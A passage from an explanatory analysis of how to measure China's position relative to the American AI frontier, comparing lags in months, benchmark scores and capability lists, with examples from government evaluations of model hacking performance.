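CSIS itself concludes that China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer to match the American frontier. If so, the relevant quantity is the largest cluster that a single Chinese developer can use, rather than the national total. The size of that cluster is much harder to observe than the number of chips sold.

### Months, scores and lists of capabilities

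A lead measured in months is easier to interpret than one measured in points because people plan in months. If software companies need six months to repair their most serious flaws, a four-month lead over an attacker would not give them enough time, whatever the gap in scores.

But a lag only measures past progress. If China's best model matches an American one from eight months ago, China could take more or less than eight months to reach today's American level. It will take longer if Chinese developers progress more slowly than American ones did, and less time if they can copy. Each month of lag is also a larger gap in capability when progress is fast. Most estimates use release dates, so they leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic says Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models proprietary too, which may make future estimates less reliable for both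 countries.

Anyone with access to two models can give them the same test and check the scores. Scores on individual tests can also expose a weakness that an average would hide. But scores lose their meaning as tests saturate, a one-point gain does not always represent the same improvement, and developers can choose tests on which their models do well. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Mythos Preview 95%, but on the private software test GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

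A list of capabilities would record which important tasks each side's models can do. UK AISI and CAISI did something similar for hacking when they counted how many software flaws each model could take to each stage of an attack. Such a list can show that one side has an ability the other lacks, even when their average scores are close.

Each yes or no on the list still needs a success rate. Kimi K3 finished the simulated network in one attempt out of ten, while the two best publicly released models did so in six and seven. If its attempts were independent, ten of them would give it a 65% chance of at least one success, so whether it has the ability depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. The list also covers only what testers thought to include, and it doesn't show how soon the other side will catch up. A side may also keep its most sensitive abilities, such as breaking a cipher,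 off any public list.
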